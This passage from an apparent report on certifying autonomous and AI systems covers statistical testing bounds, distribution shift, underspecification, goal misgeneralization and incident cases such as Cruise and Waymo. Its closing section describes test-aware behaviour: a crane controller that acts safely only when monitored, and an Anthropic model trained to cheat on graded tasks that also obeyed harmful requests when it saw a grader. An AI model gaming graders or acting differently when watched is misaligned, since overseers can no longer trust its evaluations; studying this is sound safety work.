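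Fewer injuries are also weak evidence of fewer deaths. A car could avoid most low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills at high speed. The injury data support the narrower claim that the fleet injures fewer people on the roads it uses.

### Adding a prior belief

The failure-free bound leaves out everything the applicant knew before testing. For example, a simple, well-checked emergency braking system is a reason to start with more confidence in a car. Statisticians can include such knowledge with Bayes' theorem, which updates a belief with new evidence. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, and when a test has no failures, the result depends heavily on the details they assume.

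Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the RAND problem.

1. The assessor chooses the limit to be demonstrated, p. Here it is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. The developer states a stricter engineering goal, ε. Here it is a car 100 times safer than a human driver.
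3. The assessor states θ, the probability before road testing that the car meets the goal. In the favourable example, this is 90%.
4. Among all the distributions that fit this statement, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test. For a test without deaths, it puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit. A car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest kind of bad car to detect.
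5. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n miles without a death:

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. The result depends strongly on the prior belief.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
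| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs the road test only to raise that confidence to 95% (from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1), so most of the confidence comes from before the test. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road test. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the car drives.

A failure greatly increases the testing this method requires. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. If one death occurs, then on the most sceptical reading a car that met the goal would almost never have had it, so the death is strong evidence that the car is dangerous. Starting from 90% confidence, their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the same claim, compared with about 435 million under the ordinary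 calculation.

The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, or checks on simple backup systems that contain no machine learning. A developer might also point to past successes with the same process, and Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for that argument. If a process has succeeded in all of n projects and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a 92% chance. But a project counts as a success only if its product met the target, and nobody can have measured that for very strict targets. The next project must also resemble the earlier ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are.

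Zhao and colleagues concede that supporting sufficiently strong prior beliefs remains an unsolved problem, but their method expresses the belief as a single number that an authority can challenge. For modest targets, a moderate amount of testing can make up for a weaker belief. In their example, an inspection robot is limited to one failure per 1,000 miles. The ordinary calculation requires only about 3,000 miles of testing, and a strong prior belief cuts that to under 1,000.

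### Tests that are not independent

All these formulas assume that test results are independent of one another, but real failures often cluster. In fog, a network that detects runways may get one image after another wrong, then make no errors during weeks of clear weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe how failures cluster using two numbers, the overall chance that a test fails and the chance that a failure is followed by another. If a system fails 1% of tests and its failures are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row is 0.004%, so a clean run is strong evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%. If the overall failure rate is the same but each failure has a 99% chance of being followed by another, failures come in long runs with long gaps between them.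 The chance of 1,000 clean tests is then about 90%, so passing them is almost no evidence of a lower failure rate. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method that lets assessors state how much they doubt that test results are independent, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt. Under this method, if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, continued success will eventually lower that confidence. A system with clustered failures can run without error for as long as conditions stay favourable, so a very long clean record can begin to look like an unusually long favourable spell. In some of the paper's scenarios, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none would,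 presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

Testers can reduce the problem by counting in larger units. A landing that produces 1,000 pictures is closer to one test than to 1,000, and a hundred landings on the same foggy morning count as fewer than a hundred independent tests. Spreading the tests over many days, airports and aircraft makes independence more plausible, although a shared fault can still make every aircraft fail in the same weather.

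### What an update does to earlier evidence

The formulas also assume that the system stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version drives 12 million miles, so even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound for that version is 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. The company may have hundreds of millions of miles in total, but each version has driven only a small part of them.

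Discarding all the test miles from before a software update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged, but counting them all assumes that the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the risk a bad fix can add, and that the only way they can see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining it to handle worn runway markings can change its outputs in other conditions.

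Zhao and colleagues tested how well past trends predict later ones. They fitted eight models of how software improves to 528 occasions, over 51 months, on which a human took over from a Waymo test car. The models disagreed at first, and most were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correction for their past errors, the better ones predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues advise against using them for safety approval. If the latest update has made the car much worse, the forecast won't change until the next takeover.

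Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference so that some evidence from an old version of a system can count toward a new one. The assessor must then state how confident they are that the update didn't make the system worse. This is another prior belief, used in place of some of the miles the new version hasn't driven, and it needs its own evidence. An applicant could support it with repeated tests and a comparison of the two versions on the same recorded drives.

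### When the failure log omits the type of failure

A company's records may show that a system failed without showing how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines this problem for a program that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The program can make the mistake of intervening unnecessarily or of failing to intervene when the plan is dangerous. The paper compares assessors who know which kind of mistake occurred with assessors who know only the total number of mistakes.

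Taking account of the type of mistake affects the assessment only after the program has made one, but the effect can then be enormous. In one calculation, the program makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who considers the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't.

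In a more extreme version, a single mistake reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further success can raise it. This happens when the assessor can't rule out that good programs never make one of the two kinds of mistake, because a mistake of that kind might then mean the program isn't good. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that even the best comparable programs make both kinds of mistake at some minimum rate.

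Salako and Muhammad recommend that assessors with incomplete logs work through every possible combination of failure types and use the one that gives the lowest confidence. Two failures of unknown type, for example, give three cases to check. The size of the effect depends on very strict targets and extreme worst-case beliefs, and they say they haven't matched their targets to real accident rates. The practical lesson for companies is to record the type of each failure, which is much easier than driving another billion miles.

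### Hoeffding's bound and a proposed certificate

The error rate on a set of test images is an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the true rate. For n independent test images, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than t with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). With a 5% risk of being wrong, this gives

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln 20 / 2n).

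If a network gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, its true error rate is below about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service and that the developers did not use them to choose the model. If the developers used them to pick the best of 100 models, the margin above the measured error rate grows from 1.2 to about 2 percentage points.

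Hoeffding's bound works for any average of scores between 0 and 1, but it requires more images than necessary when errors are rare. To halve the margin, the tester needs four times as many images. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 images, Hoeffding's bound on its error rate is 1.2%, whereas the failure-free bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for high-risk AI systems. A regulator would first publish an acceptable failure probability and a range of input changes the system must tolerate, such as glare or scratches on a lens. The developer would then make many altered versions of each test image and record how close the network comes to a wrong answer on each version. A statistical program fits a bell curve to these scores, adjusting them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance of an error.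 It averages the estimates over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the result is below the published failure probability.

Setting the limit in public before testing is a real improvement, because it separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the measurement. Anyone could also repeat the test without access to the network's weights. But Levy and Perl's example uses a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, and although they note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, they don't give the figure. Even if the network shows no sign of error, the margin alone must be no larger than one in a billion, so

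n ≥ ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images a second, this test would take about 73,000 years. The failure-free bound at the same confidence needs 4.6 billion images, which the same computer could process in 77 minutes. The change of formula makes the test 500 million times shorter, but collecting and labelling that many independent images would still be a huge task.

The example also mixes units. It compares aviation's limit, which applies to an hour of operation, with the chance of an error on one altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If an error on any one of them could cause an accident, the limit per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion. Braking systems usually combine several images before acting, which allows a higher limit, but the applicant would have to show how much higher.

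The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. An error rate of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a sample of a few thousand scores has no data. A standard check can therefore pass because the middle fits, even if the extremes don't. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which the method estimated 94.44% robustness against a true value of 94.61%. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but the difference is more than a million times larger than the limit they want to certify.

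The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph. In service, this would be the kind of failure that matters. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and give no measurements from a real one. Their framework could work for limits such as one error in a thousand if developers also counted ordinary errors like the missed pedestrian.

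### When the test mix differs from service

Even a large number of test hours can be misleading if the mix of conditions differs from that in service. Suppose a landing system completes one million test hours without failure. Fog accounts for 1% of its hours in service, but the test team prefers clear days, so only 1,000 of the test hours, or 0.1%, are in fog.

The overall calculation gives a bound of 3 failures per million hours. But the fog hours on their own support only 3/1,000, or 3 failures per thousand hours of fog. Since fog fills 1% of service, it could contribute

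0.01 × 3/1,000 = 30 failures per million hours of service.

That is ten times the supposed bound for the whole system, and it is consistent with the test record. The other 999,000 hours don't help unless the team can show that success in clear weather predicts success in fog.

The team needs 10,000 fog hours to bring fog's possible contribution down to 3 per million, which gives fog the same share of testing as it has in service. For a fixed number of failure-free hours, matching the operational profile gives the tightest overall bound. A team might still test fog more heavily to find faults, or because failures in fog would be more severe.

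The result also depends on the profile. If fog turns out to make up 2% of service, perhaps because the airline adds a coastal route, the possible contribution from the original 1,000 hours doubles to 60 per million, with no change to the system or its test record. For a condition with no test hours, the formula gives no upper limit.

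## Why a passed test may not carry over to new conditions

The failure-free formula sets no limit on the failure rate in a condition with no test hours, but engineers usually have some idea how a system will behave there. If the runway network has steered well in rain and in crosswinds, they can reasonably expect it to steer well in both together. That expectation is sound only if the method the network uses to compute its answer still works when the two are combined.

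An AI system that passes a test may still fail in new conditions for four reasons. The inputs in service may differ from those in the data (distribution shift). The network may rely on a cue that happened to predict the answer in the data. The data may not determine how the network behaves on other inputs, so networks with equal test scores can behave differently there. Or the controller may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. One accident can involve several of these problems, but they need different remedies.

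### When the inputs change

The runway network trained on morning images had about 45 times its usual squared error at night. The geometry that links an image to the aircraft's angle is the same at any hour, but the night images were darker than any in the training data, so training had done nothing to make the network accurate on them.

Small changes in conditions can have a large effect. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested models that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Remounting a factory camera after cleaning could cause this kind of shift without anyone thinking of it as a new condition.

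A system can also recognise an unusual condition and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The defect affected 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), excluding more of the times and places in which a fast road might flood. This reduces the risk but does not improve how the cars respond to flooded roads.

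### Cues that worked in the data

Suppose every runway in the training data is 45 metres wide, with the painted line in the middle. A network can then find the centre by measuring from the edges of the asphalt, without using the line. If an airport paves a 7.5-metre shoulder along one side, the middle of the asphalt moves by 3.75 metres, and the network would steer the aircraft that far off the line without signalling an error.

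If a vision system relies on a cue that works only at the runways it was trained on, test images from those runways can't reveal the problem, however many are collected, because the cue works in them too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around the suspicious ones. In service, the network would often examine a lesion before any doctor had marked it.

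The robot arms in *LIBERO-Plus* seem to have had a similar fault. Rewording the instructions made little difference to how often they succeeded, and further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. The scene alone was probably enough to identify the task.

Engineers can test whether a system relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue. For example, they could move the edge of the asphalt in the runway images and check that the estimate stays the same. This works only for cues that someone suspects.

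### Equal scores, different networks

In the runway example, the network can fit the training data without using the edges. Let x₁ be the aircraft's sideways position measured from the painted line and x₂ its position measured from the edges. A very simple network might estimate the position as ax₁ + bx₂. In the training data x₁ always equals x₂, so any a and b that sum to 1 give the correct position. On the widened runway, with the aircraft exactly on the line, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 3.75 metres, so the error is 3.75b. That could be anywhere from zero to 3.75 metres, depending on which values of a and b training produced.

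D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently under other conditions.

To measure it, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance choices in training. The team did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already been trained on a much bigger collection of images. The team then tested every copy on ordinary images, on images damaged in various ways, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies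 in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The fall in the average scores shows distribution shift, and the figures in brackets show underspecification. The ResNet copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was almost useless for predicting its score on pixelated ones. Two ResNet copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. The larger classifier was much more accurate on every test, but its copies still diverged. These image classifiers date from 2020 and didn't control any equipment,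 so the figures don't carry over to a modern controller, but the method of comparing copies does.

A medical test in the same paper is closer to what a certifier would want. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, without using images from one type of camera. The copies' scores varied more on that camera than on the standard test. When the team checked how closely two copies' confidence matched how often they were right, the copies were nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth.

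This matters for approval because two versions of the runway network could have the same data, reviews, signatures and test score, yet only one might cope with the new shoulder. An authority that had approved one version would therefore need fresh tests before it accepted the other, even if the applicant had changed only the random seed used in training. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing a model directly for each behaviour that the ordinary test score doesn't guarantee.

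### Learning the wrong goal

A controller can keep all its skill in new conditions and still fail. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with agents that learned simple video games by trial and error.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

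Other games gave similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. A third earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

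Langosco and colleagues also formally define what it means for an agent to learn the wrong goal. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be under an arbitrary rule of behaviour. An agent meets the definition if the first probability is higher on average but the agent earns little of the intended reward. They calculated this only for a small grid world, because doing so is impractical for larger systems. For real equipment, engineers would have to judge the agent's goal from its behaviour.

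Suppose a developer trains a port crane to set containers on a trailer, and the trailer always stands in bay 3 during training. If a trailer later parks in bay 4, the crane might still lower its container gently into bay 3, which could be empty or have a worker standing in it. The crane's speed, sway and load would all be within limits, so a device that checked only those would not detect the error. Operators would probably notice a fault more easily if the crane jerked or stalled. EASA has proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, which makes this failure more relevant to aviation.

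More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, training coins were placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent found coins wherever they were placed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that letting the agent keep learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information, also corrected the failure. A developer could use this method before freezing a controller, but would need examples of the new condition. All these remedies depend on someone noticing that the coin, or the trailer, was always in the same place.

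### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A held-out test set can supply the numerical limit that EASA's objective LM-04 requires. With 20,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

An applicant might prefer to calculate the limit from the training images and save the cost of a separate test. The limit must then hold for every network that training could have returned, because training picks the one that suits those images. If there are M possible networks and n images, the margin is

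√(ln(20M) / 2n).

The runway network has about 2,300 weights. If each is stored in 8 bits, M, the number of possible networks, is 2^18,400, and 20,000 images give a margin of 56 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 64 million images. Tighter formulas exist, but EASA's doubts about such limits for large networks still apply.

Both calculations assume that the images seen in service come from the same distribution as those used in development. EASA and Daedalean examined these guarantees in two joint projects called CoDANN, which also produced the W-shaped process. The second project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls matching input distributions "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

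The cost of a mismatch is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of landings in service takes place in conditions absent from the data, and the rest match it. If the error rate in familiar conditions is e, the overall rate can be as high as

(1 − q)e + q,

because the network might be wrong every time in the new conditions. With e at 1% and q at 3%, the limit rises to about 4%. To support a claim of one error per million landings, the applicant would have to show that fewer than one landing in a million falls outside the data. No set of test images can show that, since the images contain only the conditions that someone collected.

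The applicant therefore has to argue separately that the data are complete and representative. The MLEAP researchers found that the argument for completeness usually rests on expert judgement. A generalisation bound can still expose a network that has merely memorised its training images, but it can't be more reliable than the experts' opinion of the data. Cima and colleagues propose checking during operation whether each input fits the development distribution, which moves part of the problem to a run-time monitor.

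### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right but still struck her. According to a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recall document, the software wrongly classified its collision with her as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and pulled her forward.

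A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises an investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

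Pulling over is sensible after many kinds of collision. A company could stage hundreds of side impacts and confirm that the car pulls over each time, without learning what it would do if a person were underneath it. A human driver who had hit someone would almost certainly know not to drive on, even without having practised for that situation. This is one of the abilities that a driving test assumes people have.

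According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that its old software might have led to another such accident, with someone at risk of serious harm, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. To demonstrate a lower rate by driving alone, Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without one. Yet if each of the 950 recalled cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would encounter the hazard once every three and a half months to three years. Testers could have staged it with a dummy on a closed site in an afternoon, but only if they had thought of it. NHTSA's later summary defines the condition narrowly, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path.

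California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that the state said, among other things, that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless fleet two days after the suspension. An authority that relies on field reports to find untested conditions needs complete reports.

### Waymo and the school buses

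In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes one cause in unusual detail.

Waymo's software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

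The update to one part of the software had changed the inputs to another part, which then responded wrongly, even though the roads and buses were the same as before. This is distribution shift produced inside the system, and it can make a component's old test results obsolete even if the component itself has not changed. Engineers who tested the new predictor only for accuracy might have found it better than the old one.

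Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the defect and no collisions. But the violations continued, and in a letter of 20 November the Austin school district counted five incidents that month after software updates, according to *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Republic World, 2026). By late January the district had documented 23 in all, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

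At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo had given another explanation for an incident in Atlanta the previous year, saying that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

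The same school bus violation can therefore come from the prediction software, the sensors' view or a person in an office. Replaying the original failure can show that the fix works for that cause, but it is weak evidence of how the vehicle will behave around school buses in general. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported completing the remedy.

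Waymo says it has further improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). But that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a witness. NHTSA has not yet published its findings on the causes.

### Tests aimed at the gap

Engineers can simulate a new condition by leaving one they already have out of the training data. For the runway system, they could train a network on every airport except one, test it on that airport, and repeat this for each of the others. The tests with night images and the unfamiliar eye camera were of this type, and both revealed weaknesses that ordinary held-out images had missed.

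Results from withheld airports apply to the training procedure more than to the finished product, which normally learns from all the airports. Because of underspecification, the product may also behave differently from the tested networks, so engineers should train several copies with different seeds. The sample size is the number of airports, however many images come from each. If networks pass at all 20 withheld airports, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar airports where one would fail is still about 14%. This limit assumes that the next airport comes from the same population as the first 20, so it doesn't apply to an airport with a feature that none of them has.

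Automatic search looks for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a prototype collision-avoidance system.

1. A search program takes control of the chance events in a simulator, such as how the other aircraft manoeuvres.
2. It earns a reward when two aircraft come dangerously close, and a larger one when the events leading up to this are more probable.
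3. After many attempts, it returns the likeliest sequences it has found that end in a near collision.

The search found more near collisions than ordinary random simulation did, and those it found were more likely to occur. It therefore gives engineers failures worth fixing, whereas a search without the probability term might return only extremely unlikely coincidences. If the search finds nothing, the evidence is weaker, because it can vary only what the simulator represents and may have searched badly.

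Engineers also have to repeat the search for failures after retraining. In a mathematical analysis of a simple type of network, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, could triple its error while barely affecting another network of the same type that was trained independently. A retrained network could therefore pass tests for all the old failures and still have different ones.

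In fault injection, testers deliberately freeze a camera image, corrupt a number in memory or delay a message, then observe whether the whole system stays safe. The damaged images in the table above are a simple version for cameras, and at their most severe they left ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 9% to 61%. Choosing the right fault and moment matters as much as running many trials. Jha and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Several weeks of random faults produced no dangerous outcome, but when they used a statistical model to predict when a fault would do the most harm, they found 561 dangerous faults in less than four hours.

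A team that relied on the random trials would have called the software robust. This is a good reason to ask an applicant how it chose the faults, as well as how many it injected. All three methods can justify rejecting a controller or show where it needs work, but none can justify certifying it for a condition missing from the data, the simulator and the list of faults.

### The comparison with human drivers

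Defenders of automated systems reply that people fail in novel conditions too, so the systems should be judged by whether they cause less harm overall than people do. This argument has considerable merit. Five human drivers also illegally passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still.

Requiring a machine to handle every conceivable surprise would hold it to a standard that no person meets. Even trained pilots handle some emergencies well and fail in others. In January 2009, a crew landed on the Hudson River after a flock of geese disabled both engines, and everyone survived. In June of that year, an Air France crew stalled an intact airliner over the Atlantic after ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and all 228 people on board died.

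Waymo's safety record gives the argument some support. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicted an impact at about 14 mph with a fully attentive human driver. If so, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy of the predicted impact. These figures come from Waymo, and the 14 mph prediction depends on how Waymo modeled the human driver, including whether an attentive driver would have gone more slowly outside a school at arrival time.

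Comparing the accident rates of self-driving cars and human drivers works best for frequent, independent accidents on the same roads, where the past rate is a good guide to the future one. The comparison also has to cover the specific behavior in question. When CBS News asked about school buses, Waymo cited its injury record for all driving, which can be excellent even if its cars are worse than people near buses. To compare the two near buses, an analyst would need violations per bus encounter for both, recorded by the same cameras. A good average also doesn't justify leaving a known defect in place. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

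Shared failures are a more serious problem. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same condition. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed about these events, covers 3,871 vehicles.

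Suppose a driverless fleet causes 30 crashes a year, and the same number of human drivers would cause 60. Suppose also that about once every ten years, some unforeseen condition makes 500 of the cars crash in one morning. The fleet's long-run average is then 80 crashes a year, more than the human drivers' 60. But there is a 61% chance that no such morning occurs in the first five years, and the fleet would then appear to have halved the number of crashes. Adding more cars with the same software would add miles to the record but little evidence about such mornings.

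Even if the long-run averages were equal, a city might reasonably prefer 60 crashes spread over each year to 600 on a single day every ten years, because its hospitals could treat the injured if the crashes were spread out. This objection is weaker if an operator can stop the fleet quickly or if the worst shared failure only leaves cars stationary. It is strongest for vehicles that can't just stop, such as aircraft.

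Shared software can also be corrected quickly. Waymo installed its school bus correction in every affected car within 12 days, and no campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. However, the fault had also spread through the fleet in a software release.

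## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

A machine can also do worse in service than in tests under the same outside conditions if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. In the best-known case, which involved no AI, Volkswagen spent about seven years selling diesel cars that behaved this way, and regulators approved the cars.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

To certify a car's emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on a laboratory test in which the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen's software detected this test and turned the full emission controls on only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software read the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's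 running time and the air pressure. On rollers the wheels turn but nobody steers, so the software could detect the test with a few simple rules.

The California air regulator's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covers four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Laboratory tests triggered these cars' clean settings, so more of the same tests would not have caught them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable emissions analysers in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

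Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for the gap between its cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. This was hard to rule out because such a gap can have innocent causes. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted only in September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation, that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

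The EPA then told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for such "defeat devices", according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). The agency could now choose any driving pattern that might occur in normal use, so a car could no longer recognise a test from the published schedule. The European Union made on-road measurement part of type approval for new car models in 2017.

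The case shows that a program needs little information to recognise a fixed test. It is not evidence that a learned system would start behaving differently under test by itself, because people designed both calibrations and the rule for switching between them.

### How training could produce the same pattern

Suppose a developer trains a port crane's controller by trial and error to move containers quickly, with a penalty for letting them swing. The penalty applies only when a measuring device is attached, which happens in some of the training runs, and the device's messages also reach the controller. The highest score then goes to a controller that moves containers gently when it receives the messages and fast when it doesn't. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever some input differs between test and service and the scoring rewards different behaviour in the two cases.

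OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model looks correct in training, as did the CoinRun agent that later ran past the coin.

Signs of a test can also make a system behave worse, the reverse of the Volkswagen pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an extreme case that Anthropic researchers produced on purpose. They trained a copy of the company's Claude model on the worst automatically scored tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The copy cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on requests that involved no grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it also went along with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

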